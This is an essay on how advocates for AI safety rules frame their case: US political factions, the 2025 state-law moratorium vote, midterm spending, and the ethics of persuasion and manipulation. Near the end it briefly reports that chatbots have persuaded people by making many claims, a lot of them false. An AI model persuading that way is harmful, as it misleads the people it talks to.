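Three of these groups had different aims, but all recommend concrete examples of harm that has already happened. Agreement between groups with different aims is stronger evidence than agreement between allies, but Trippenbach and colleagues and FrameWorks already preferred to talk about present harm. Engagious's recommendation is stronger evidence because its researchers had expected that starting with familiar problems would be enough to make catastrophe believable, and they say they didn't foresee the need for a real incident.

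The advice to play down extinction depends more on the adviser's aim. Trippenbach and colleagues give it because they want people to act soon, and FrameWorks gives it because it thinks the fear is mistaken. Neither measured whether hearing an argument about extinction changes people's minds. FrameWorks and Engagious also disagree about whether the public should be more or less afraid, and message tests can't settle that because it depends on how dangerous AI is.

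An ordinary survey experiment could settle the question about persuasion. Researchers would randomly assign people to read a company chief's warning, an account of the break-in, FrameWorks' definition or an unrelated text, then ask everyone how likely they think a catastrophe is and whether they support a particular law. To learn about people who aren't worried, researchers would have to ask people some weeks beforehand whether they are worried, and recruit enough of those who say no.

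## Should advocates of AI rules make a different case to each political camp?

To pass a law requiring AI companies to submit new models to outside testers, Nora would need votes from American politicians with quite different worries. Gage (2026), in *The AI factions*, counts six factions in American AI politics. Most of what they say to voters is about four worries.

Some people fear a catastrophe because they think companies are building AI systems that nobody knows how to control, and that by the time there is proof of the danger it may be too late to act. Nicastro (2026), in *Will Conservatives Constrain the Machines?*, recounts how Jacob Coxon quit Anthropic in September 2026 because he believed it was building something that could "kill us all by the end of the decade". Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment work, said Coxon was right and put the odds of such a disaster above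 10%. This camp wants binding rules on the leading companies now, and wants both parties to support them.

Left-wing populists care less about the technology than about who controls it. They see a few very rich people making decisions for everybody else. They want Democrats to stand up to the industry, and its donations to embarrass any politician who takes them.

Conservatives who put faith, family and work first think AI threatens things that a market can't price. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, told his party to choose between being "the party of the boardroom" and "the party of the covenant", committed to the family, the small town and the dignity of labour (Senator Hawley's office, *Hawley Keynotes American Compass New World Gala*). In March 2026 the Heritage Foundation, the Family Policy Alliance and other groups formed a coalition for tougher AI rules (Axios, *New conservative group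 launches push for tougher AI rules*, 2026).

The fourth camp opposes most new rules. Its members expect AI to make people far richer, and they think regulation protects the big firms that can afford it and helps China catch up. They want one federal law to replace the states' laws. Jodey Arrington, a Republican congressman, argues for erring on the side of innovation (Foxhall and Dey, 2026, *U.S. should err on the side of AI innovation, U.S. Rep. says*). In *The Dangerous Ideology Behind the AI Warnings*, Sankar (2026) also criticizes the people giving the warnings. Many of them belong to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good, and Sankar thinks they want to decide the future for everyone else.

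Several of these camps share the premise that a small group nobody elected is taking over decisions that belong to everyone, but they disagree about which group it is.

### The vote of 99 to 1

In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI laws as part of President Trump's budget bill. Microsoft, Meta and White House technology advisers supported the ban, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025). Supporters said a patchwork of state laws made it harder for American firms to compete with China. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban from the bill.

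People opposed the ban for a wide range of reasons. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator, thought it would undermine state laws on children's online safety and consumer privacy, according to Inside Privacy's *Senate nixes state AI enforcement moratorium for now*. Maria Cantwell, a Democrat who sponsored the amendment with her, defended state laws against robocalls and deepfakes. Most Republican governors wrote to Congress to oppose the ban, and Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas praised Blackburn for defending states' rights. Other Republicans worried about jobs, or about losing grants that pay for internet connections. PBS's *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states* reports that parents whose children had died after online harms asked senators to strike the ban. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican in the House, celebrated the result for the sake of both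 states' rights and safety, posting, "Federalism is preserved and humans are safe for now."

The ban's opponents agreed for different reasons, and nobody had to give up a premise. But the 99 votes overstate how much senators agreed. Ted Cruz, the ban's main champion in the Senate, had made a deal with Blackburn to shorten it to five years and exempt some state laws. *Federal AI moratorium dies on the vine* (Goodwin, 2025) explains that the deal collapsed and both of them then voted to remove the ban. Cruz hadn't changed his mind. *Ted Cruz* (Bolt, 2026) reports that a year later he was still arguing that free markets and free speech should drive AI.

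It is also easier to agree to reject a proposal than to pass one. Once the ban was gone, Tennessee could protect children and California could regulate companies, and neither had to accept the other's law. Supporters of a federal testing law would have to agree on who does the testing and what happens when a model fails.

In *The flood*, Leicht describes how this can go wrong. A later draft of a federal law offered what Leicht considers real gains in safety, but in exchange it overrode many state laws. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a safety group, rejected it and ran advertisements that ignored the safety provisions and linked overriding state laws to civil rights violations, murders and school shootings. The group may have been right that the state laws were worth more, and Leicht accepts that this is arguable. But the advertisements gave voters no idea that the draft addressed the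 danger the group cares most about.

### The dispute over strategy

Public First Action, a safety group that Anthropic helps to fund, makes a separate case to each party. Two former congressmen, the Republican Chris Stewart and the Democrat Brad Carson, founded the group, which works with one campaign fund for Republicans, another for Democrats and a third for both. Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the group announced a $15 million project to support Republicans. The project began with more than $7 million of advertising for Hawley and three other members of Congress. Later advertisements were to back a dozen Republicans who wanted tighter control over semiconductors, so fear of China, usually an argument against AI rules, was here a reason to support one.

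The best argument for this approach is trust, since a Republican who hears the case from Stewart can't dismiss it as something Democrats say. The approach also suits a time when Republicans hold the White House. A reader commenting on Transformer, a newsletter about AI, argued that a purely left-wing movement won't persuade a right-wing administration. The reader also thought that mass unemployment and human extinction would horrify the populist right if advocates described them in its own language rather than as more items on a progressive list.

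themayadecline (2026), who managed Zohran Mamdani's general election campaign for mayor of New York, wants one message for everybody. The author now advises Guardrails Alliance, a group that attacks the AI industry's political power. The November post, *I was Zohran's campaign manager*, argues that any rule, such as a pause in development, that greatly reduces the chance of a catastrophe will also reduce the companies' profits, so they will fight it, including Anthropic, whatever its reputation. On this view, campaigners for AI safety are already in a fight over corporate power, and the left and the unions have long experience of winning such fights with a popular message. Campaigns for laws about lost jobs or denied health benefits help too, because those laws also cost the companies money.

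It is doubtful that AI companies are the main opponents of a law, because a rule that binds every company can protect a cautious firm from less cautious rivals. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI both supported slowing down in September 2026. Even if the companies are the main opponents, that doesn't mean voters will find corporate power the best reason to pass the law. Someone who admires technology companies might still want their products tested.

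In *AI safety has been getting polarization wrong*, posted on 30 November, garrison (2026) disputes the fear that partisan champions will drive the other party away. He thinks adopting a popular position makes a politician look better without making the position look worse. Trump backed down on tariffs under intense partisan criticism because the tariffs were unpopular. When Bernie Sanders, a left-wing senator, opposed Flock surveillance cameras, right-wing users shared his post with comments such as "Bernie sucks, but this is based", meaning that they agreed with him. garrison also calls Trump the key decision-maker and argues that changing his position will take far more public attention to AI, much of which partisans with big audiences can generate.

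These examples are good evidence that partisan attacks can hurt a leader whose policy is unpopular. They are weaker evidence about what ordinary Republicans will think of AI rules after Sanders has campaigned for them for two years. In survey experiments, voters often changed their views more after learning their leader's position than after hearing arguments. Trump gave Republicans such a cue in September, when he called AI risk a "HOAX". Two days later, Politico published a poll on what people would do if they were developing AI and saw signs that it could destroy humanity. According to Wilkins (2026), in *Democrat and Republican Politicians Are Both Terrified*, 55% of Republicans and 66% of Democrats would stop. But respondents had to assume that the signs of danger were there, which Trump disputes.

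Garrison also wants money to go to right-wing groups, so the post doesn't conflict with Public First Action's project. It does conflict with the view of someone like Leicht, who argues in *Don’t Build An AI Safety Movement* that a mass movement would taint existing support for safety rules, because people would associate the rules with astroturfing, meaning paid campaigns that pose as spontaneous ones. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* argues instead that people are already angry about AI and need a broad coalition to turn their anger into politics. It was published after a violent attack that some opponents of AI had celebrated.

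### A debate among conservatives in Dallas

*AI loses a Dallas debate* (Smith, 2026) describes an event on 9 September 2026 at which two men who disagree about AI each tried to persuade a hard-right audience. Joe Allen, a former editor on Steve Bannon's *War Room* podcast, called data centres incubators for "algorithmic immigrants" that had already broken out and invaded other companies. He said technology was deranging children and people like him lived with the decisions of billionaires who had never consulted them. Joe Lonsdale, a venture capitalist and co-founder of the data company Palantir, placed AI in an American tradition of railroads, Kitty Hawk and the 747. He compared complaints about AI to "Black Lives Matter hysteria" and suggested that Chinese propaganda was behind them.

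Both men argued from premises the audience was likely to hold. Allen appealed to border control, the protection of children and resentment of elites, while Lonsdale appealed to national greatness and suspicion of China and of the left. Allen also challenged Lonsdale's claim about China, pointing out that it relied partly on a report citing 200 little-seen accounts. Allen's own weak point was his remedy, government intervention, which he called "big daddy gummint" and which many conservatives distrust.

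Smith thought Allen dominated, but reports no vote or survey of the audience, so we can't tell how many people changed their minds or which line persuaded them. The organisers had brought together people from the political right, which was already divided over AI, and some may have arrived agreeing with Allen. Allen's line about immigrants would also alienate Mamdani's voters.

### What the midterms can't tell us

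Political groups focused on AI spent $72.3 million on the midterm elections of 3 November 2026, according to Gage. The industry's side spent $27.9 million and its critics spent $44.4 million.

| Network | Main backers | What it wants | Results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Venture capitalists and OpenAI's president | Light rules, set by one federal law | Lost all three competitive races it entered; won mostly in safe seats |
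| Public First | Anthropic and its staff | Binding rules on leading AI companies | Four Democrats won; four Republicans lost and one won |
| Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together | Technology workers, teachers' unions, Democratic donors | Less power for the industry | All 11 of their targets lost |

The populists' record doesn't prove that their message works. One senator was on both groups' lists, so they had ten targets between them. Nine were Republicans, in a year when Democrats gained more than 40 House seats. If each of those nine had an 85% chance of losing anyway, all nine would lose about 23% of the time if the races were independent. The real chance would be higher, because a national swing moves many races together.

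Party explains much of the rest of the results. Public First supported candidates in both parties for the same reason. The Democrats it backed won, and most of the Republicans lost. In one Florida district, the industry's network, which favors lighter rules, backed the Democrat, Jared Moskowitz. He beat a Republican backed by Public First, which is on the safety side.

Many of the advertisements weren't about AI either. In *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, Koltai (2026) analysed more than 300 online video campaigns. One told voters in Utah that a Democrat had "fought back against MAGA", and another praised a Texas Republican as a "MAGA warrior". In New York, supporters of Alex Bores, a Democrat who campaigned for AI safety, complained in *Consider supporting Alex Bores* that the industry's attack advertisements never mentioned his position on AI safety.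 Bores lost his primary, even though Public First's Democratic fund had spent heavily on him. If advertisements like these change votes, that isn't evidence of which arguments for or against AI rules are persuasive.

Polls differ on how much AI mattered to voters. Mills (2026), in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*, quotes a Republican pollster, Brent Buchanan, who found AI drove 1% of votes, fewer than any other issue. In an NBC exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor. Both could be right, since a voter can consider AI a major factor and still care more about prices.

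The clearest results came from local votes on data centres, where the side opposing development won 40 of 41. These voters were at least deciding on the issue itself. But someone may vote against a data centre because of electricity bills or noise rather than AI. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns, thought voters were mostly angry that they seemed to be losing control of the world around them.

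### Do separate messages look two-faced?

Someone will probably compare the cases made to each camp. Google publishes an archive of political advertisements, which Koltai used. Opponents also look for hidden backers, and one of their targets is Humans First, which campaigns on the right against data centres. The Dossier's *Astroturf and EA Dollars* says that left-wing effective altruists built the group and disguised it for conservatives. Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, replies that industry insiders and political groups are promoting such charges for their own ends, but grants that well-funded groups are trying to spread warnings about AI.

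Nobody seems to have measured how much support a campaign loses when voters find out that it makes a different case to each camp. As a hypothetical example, suppose a populist message raises Republicans' support for a law by one point and a message written for conservatives raises it by three, but any Republican who learns what the same campaign tells Democrats ends up five points below where he started. The conservative message still does better on average unless more than a quarter of Republicans find out. If it raises support by only two points, a one-point advantage that is closer to what the large studies of tailoring suggest, the limit falls to one in seven.

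Much also depends on whether the messages contradict each other. An organisation that praises one candidate for fighting MAGA and another for being a MAGA warrior can't be supporting both for the reasons it gives. Stewart and Carson give different reasons, but theirs are compatible. Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026) reports that when the group announced its fundraising in June, Carson talked about public demand for safeguards and Stewart about protecting children and defending American workers. Both statements were in the same press release, so a reporter who compared them would have had nothing to expose.

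### Does a single message lose people?

The populist premise has left-wing origins, but some on the right share it. In its launch video, the conservative coalition blamed "the richest companies in history" for spending hundreds of millions to prevent safeguards. In Dallas, Allen made much the same complaint about billionaires. In the British survey, a slogan about billionaires was the only one that appealed to both Green and Reform supporters.

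The message loses people who think successful companies have earned their position, such as those who agree with Cruz or Lonsdale. That loss may be smaller than it sounds, since untailored arguments usually move opponents a little. The bigger risk is that listeners will see the message as part of a campaign against their party. That depends more on what the campaigners do than on how they word the message, and the populist groups spent 2026 mostly trying to defeat Republicans.

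Tomorrow Together opposed Tom Barrett, a Michigan Republican, who lost. In July he had joined two Democrats in introducing a bill to require human control over the military's use of lethal AI weapons. Someone who wants binding rules on AI might reasonably have preferred a Democrat in his seat. But a Republican considering supporting the next bill may notice that introducing this one didn't help Barrett.

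## Is it honest to argue from premises you do not hold?

Public First Action can send a Republican to talk to Republicans, but an advocate working alone often has to argue from beliefs that her audience holds and she doesn't. Some people feel there is something false about that, as did some of the liberals who refused to use a conservative message about the environment.

The English philosopher John Locke described this practice in 1689 under its old name, argument *ad hominem*, which meant to "press a man with consequences drawn from his own principles or concessions". Locke grouped it with two other ways of winning an argument: citing an authority the opponent would be embarrassed to contradict, and demanding that the opponent accept a proof or find a better one. He thought all three could silence people, but only evidence about the subject itself could teach them anything.

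Suppose the critic shows the free-market believer that his belief in fair competition clashes with his opposition to breaking up the company. She has shown that at least one of his views is wrong, but not that she is right. The mistake could be his belief in fair competition, which neither of them has examined. Locke allowed that losing such an argument might make a person readier to accept the truth, but the person would still have to learn it some other way.

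That complaint is about proof, not honesty. According to Longaker's *The Unethical Ad Hominem*, Locke tolerated arguments from an opponent's concessions in his own public disputes over religious toleration, but objected on ethical grounds to attacking people for the company they kept.

### Saying openly that the premise isn't yours

Rawls thought that citizens arguing about fundamental laws owe each other reasons that everyone could reasonably accept, which he called public reason. But some people think their religion or philosophy rules out the principles of a free society. In *The Idea of Public Reason Revisited* (1997), he suggests reasoning from conjecture with them. The speaker argues from what she takes to be their basic doctrines and tries to show that they can accept those principles after all. Rawls says she must be sincere, explain openly what she is doing, and say that she doesn't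 assert the premises she is arguing from.

Bernie Sanders did something like this in 2015 at Liberty University, an evangelical Christian institution. Stevens and Clayton's *Further Thoughts on Talking to the Unreasonable* recounts that he made clear he was a secular Jew, then quoted the New Testament to argue that Christians should see income inequality as one of the great moral issues of the time.

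Schwartzman (2012), in *The Ethics of Reasoning from Conjecture*, defends arguing from premises you do not hold as an answer to the standard criticism that Rawls's theory can't settle a conflict between public reasons and religious ones. Someone who puts God's law first won't care much about public reasons, but may listen to an argument that God's law supports a free society. Schwartzman claims only that this is possible with some such people. He responds to the objections that the speaker is insincere, is imposing her own culture, and lacks the authority to interpret someone else's beliefs.

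A speaker can answer the charge of insincerity by saying that she doesn't share the premise, since she then isn't pretending to believe it. Baldwin Wong, another defender of conjecture, adds that she must be willing to change her own mind during the conversation. Few campaigners could promise that, because canvassers go out to win support for a law and don't intend to reconsider their own.

Disclosure may also make the argument less persuasive. Stevens and Clayton agree that disclosure makes conjecture honest, but doubt that it makes conjecture look honest. A speaker who says "I think there is good evidence against your belief, but if I held it, I would support this law" has told the truth, but may still sound patronising. The usual experiments on moral reframing can't show how much support a speaker would lose by admitting this, because they use unsigned articles.

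Conjecture accepts people's starting points for the sake of argument. Critics call it disrespectful because they think it is arrogant for an outsider to explain a faith to people who have spent their lives in it. Stevens and Clayton think politicians often sound arrogant when they announce the true meaning of Islam or Christianity, but they see this as a practical problem, not a reason to reject conjecture in principle. Repeating your own premises to people who reject them isn't obviously more respectful.

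An outsider can also get the tradition wrong. She may quote scripture to people whose church tells them to defer to its leaders on what scripture means. Some Muslims hold that nobody can properly understand the Qur'an without reading it in Arabic. Schwartzman suggests she set out her scholarly credentials. If no amount of study would satisfy the believers, she can reply that a doctrine no outsider can learn is a poor basis for laws that bind everyone. Political outsiders make similar mistakes, such as assuming that conservatives don't care about the poor. In Reinero and colleagues' experiments, care was most conservatives' top value.

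Stevens and Clayton conclude that insiders should usually do the persuading, unless their community would punish them for it. On that view, Stewart should talk to Republicans about AI even if Carson could make the same argument.

Rawls also denied that giving each group its own justification amounts to a justification that citizens share. This bears on campaigns that make different cases to different audiences. But he was thinking of constitutional principles and basic justice, and a law on testing AI models probably falls outside that. Sunstein would be content if each group had a good reason of its own.

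### Four ways to use a listener's beliefs

Whether Nora is honest when she argues for her testing law depends on what she does with the premise.

Nora can show Sam what follows from his own values. He cares about customers getting what companies promise, and he thinks AI companies exaggerate. Nora tells him that she thinks the products are more powerful than he thinks they are, but that if he is right, outside tests will expose the exaggeration. In making this argument, she asserts only the conditional claim, which she believes.

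A campaigner can stress a true reason that isn't her main one. Suppose she tells a group of parents that outside tests could catch chatbots that encourage children to hurt themselves. She believes this and cares about it, but she campaigns mainly because she fears catastrophe, and she wouldn't have given up her evenings for the chatbot problem alone. People do this all the time. For example, a man who wants a park for his dog might tell the council that children could play there.

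A writer can mislead readers by implying that she holds values she doesn't. Suppose Nora has never thought much of patriotism, but she covers her leaflet about an AI law in flags and signs it "Patriots for Safe AI". Even if everything she writes about the law is true, readers end up with a false belief about her. That belief may help persuade them, since people tend to trust someone who shares their cause to judge which laws serve it. She could ask herself whether the leaflet would still persuade readers who knew she didn't share their patriotism.

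But many advocates who borrow an audience's language aren't pretending. One participant in Isiminger and Giner-Sorolla's study chose the conservative message about the environment and explained that not being conservative "doesn't mean that I don't believe those things either". A liberal who ranks love of country fifth among her values can sincerely appeal to it, as long as she doesn't imply that she ranks it first.

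Finally, Nora can use a premise she believes is false. Suppose her listeners think chatbots eavesdrop on their phone calls. Nora thinks they don't, but promises that her law will stop the eavesdropping. On Jackson's account, she is inviting the audience to rely on evidence she doesn't have. She could honestly say that testers would find any eavesdropping, as long as she also says she doubts there is any.

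### Where manipulation begins

Philosophers disagree about what manipulation is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) sorts most accounts into those that treat it as bypassing reason, as trickery or as pressure. If manipulation had to bypass reason completely, as people imagine subliminal advertising does, Nora would not be manipulating anyone in any of the four cases, because she always offers reasons, but neither would somebody who uses guilt trips, which most people call manipulative.

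Other accounts are more demanding. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence, which fits an unsigned leaflet but not nagging, since everyone notices nagging. Radim Belohrad thinks manipulation depends on the speaker hiding her intention. Noggle, in *Manipulation*, defines it as influence that works by introducing a mistake into someone's thinking. *Interpersonal Manipulation* says the most influential account is a related one, which treats manipulation as trickery, but argues that this account fails where it matters most.

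*Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?* (Breakey, 2023) is the most useful guide for advocates because it deals with people who sincerely believe their conclusion and argue for it with true premises. In Breakey's example, Anna and Bob are discussing abortion. Anna knows facts about fetal development that would make Bob doubt her position. She thinks they shouldn't, so she keeps them to herself. Breakey calls this rational manipulation and thinks it is usually wrong. Bob wants to decide on all the evidence he would consider relevant, and Anna's method works only because he doesn't know she is filtering it.

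Breakey doesn't object to emphasizing some reasons over others, because nobody has time to mention everything. That excuse weakens as a conversation goes on. He also thinks the listener's expectations matter. Jurors know that lawyers leave things out, and nobody expects a salesman to list his rivals' advantages. The danger of misleading people comes when the roles are unclear. A poster from a campaign group is plainly advocacy, but a canvasser who listens without judging and shares a painful memory can seem more like a friend, so she has more reason to volunteer facts that weaken her case.

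These accounts mostly agree about Nora:

| What Nora does | Does she hide her intention? | Does she introduce a mistake? | Does she suppress evidence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shows what follows from Sam's values and says where she disagrees | No | No | No |
| Leads with children, though she worries more about catastrophe | Only if she conceals her main aim | Only if parents end up wrong about the law | Only if she leaves out a fact because it would put them off |
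| Poses as a patriot | Yes | Yes, about herself | Yes, if her real views would put readers off |
| Promises to stop eavesdropping she doesn't believe in | Yes, since she wants the law for another reason | Yes, or she strengthens one | Yes, her reasons for doubting it |

The hard case is the speech to parents, and it is the one that AI campaigners face most often.

### Jobs first, catastrophe later

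Trippenbach and colleagues plan to win attention by raising harms to jobs and children, then push for testing and other rules that would also cover catastrophes. They defend this by arguing that these harms are real and that people act on dangers connected to their own lives. They also published the plan, so it is not secret, although a parent who sees an advertisement is unlikely to have read it.

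Whether this is honest depends on how well the reason fits the law. Testing could catch a chatbot that harms children, so a parent who supports the law on that ground gets what the campaign offered her. Jobs are a worse fit, because tests and audits can show whether a system is dangerous but don't stop an employer from replacing his staff with a safe one. A worker who signs a petition to protect his job and gets a testing law has made a mistake that the campaign encouraged. Messages about jobs ranked first in the message test, so the most appealing theme is also the hardest to use honestly for these rules. Campaigners could add a measure that helps workers, or use jobs to get people interested in AI and then give other reasons for testing.

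They might also reply that their motives are nobody else's business. *Motive Matters* describes a common view among liberal theorists that it doesn't matter what a policy's supporters privately believe if the policy survives a free and fair public debate. Schwartzman disagrees, at least about officials. According to a profile of his work, he argues that insincere officials disrespect the people they govern and corrupt the debate that good decisions depend on.

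A more practical reason to disclose a motive is that it helps others predict what you will do later. Suppose Nora asks a trade union to spend a year campaigning with her. If Congress then offers strict testing in exchange for dropping every protection for workers, she will be tempted to accept. The union's leaders would want to know that before they commit, and they have much more at stake than someone glancing at a poster. She should therefore tell them what she fears most.

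### Calming people in order to discuss bias

FrameWorks tells campaigners to explain that AI isn't conscious, an explanation that seemed to calm people who feared a takeover. The institute defends this advice by calling the fear a misconception that distracts from present harms such as bias. If so, correcting it is no more manipulative than telling a nervous passenger that turbulence rarely brings down aircraft.

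But people could lose control of a system that isn't conscious. A communicator who knows that serious researchers fear this, and leaves it out to keep listeners calm, is doing what Anna did to Bob. Breakey excuses a scientist who doesn't mention pseudoscience, since nobody expects her to. That excuse is hard to apply here, because most of the AI experts in Field's survey thought that researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. The communicator could fix the problem with one sentence saying that some researchers worry about losing control of AI, but that the communicator thinks present harms deserve attention first.

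An advocate who privately expects a takeover but calms people to get them talking about bias would be doing something worse, because she would be encouraging a belief she thinks is false and dangerous to the people who hold it.

### Would it work as well for a false claim?

An argument can be honest and still be a poor guide to the truth. In *Guided By The Beauty Of Our Weapons* (Slate Star Codex, 2017), the psychiatrist Scott Alexander distinguishes symmetric weapons, which work equally well for everyone, from asymmetric ones, which work better for people who are right. Moving documentaries are symmetric, because a health agency can make one about a smoker with lung cancer and a tobacco company can make one about a man whose cancer came from asbestos. Alexander thinks patient, good-faith debate is asymmetric, because under good conditions the side that is right can bring better evidence.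 Such debate is slow and reaches few people. He doesn't tell anyone to give up symmetric methods while opponents use them, but he thinks a side that relies on them wins only by luck.

Likelihood ratios make this more exact. Suppose, using invented numbers throughout, that a good writer can produce a stirring patriotic case for 90% of good laws and 85% of bad ones. The ratio is about 1.06, so hearing such a case should move an undecided listener from 50% to about 51%. If independent test records support 80% of true claims about AI systems and 10% of false ones, the ratio is 8, and such a record should move the same listener from 50% to about 89%.

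Moral reframing has worked for causes on both sides, but whether it favours the truth depends on how it persuades. Feinberg and Willer's article on military spending seems to have worked by convincing liberals that the military reduces inequality, a factual claim that readers can check. Reframing of this kind favours the truth about as much as readers' checking does. When reframing works because readers take the author for an ally, it would win support for a bad law just as well as for a good one. Piling up facts isn't a safe alternative if nobody checks them, since chatbots have persuaded people by making many claims, a lot of them false.

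Locke's objection applies here too. Alexander writes that logic, done right, can only prove true things, but that holds only if the premises are true. An argument from the listener's beliefs supports whatever follows from them, true or false. A man selling a fake cure will do well among people who already distrust doctors, and his reasoning may be valid. So an advocate who argues from a premise she hasn't examined can't count on the method to lead to the truth, even if she is open about doing so.

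An honest method of persuasion can work as well for a bad cause as for a good one. Almost every bad law does some good for somebody, so an advocate who looks hard enough can usually find a true reason for it that suits her audience.
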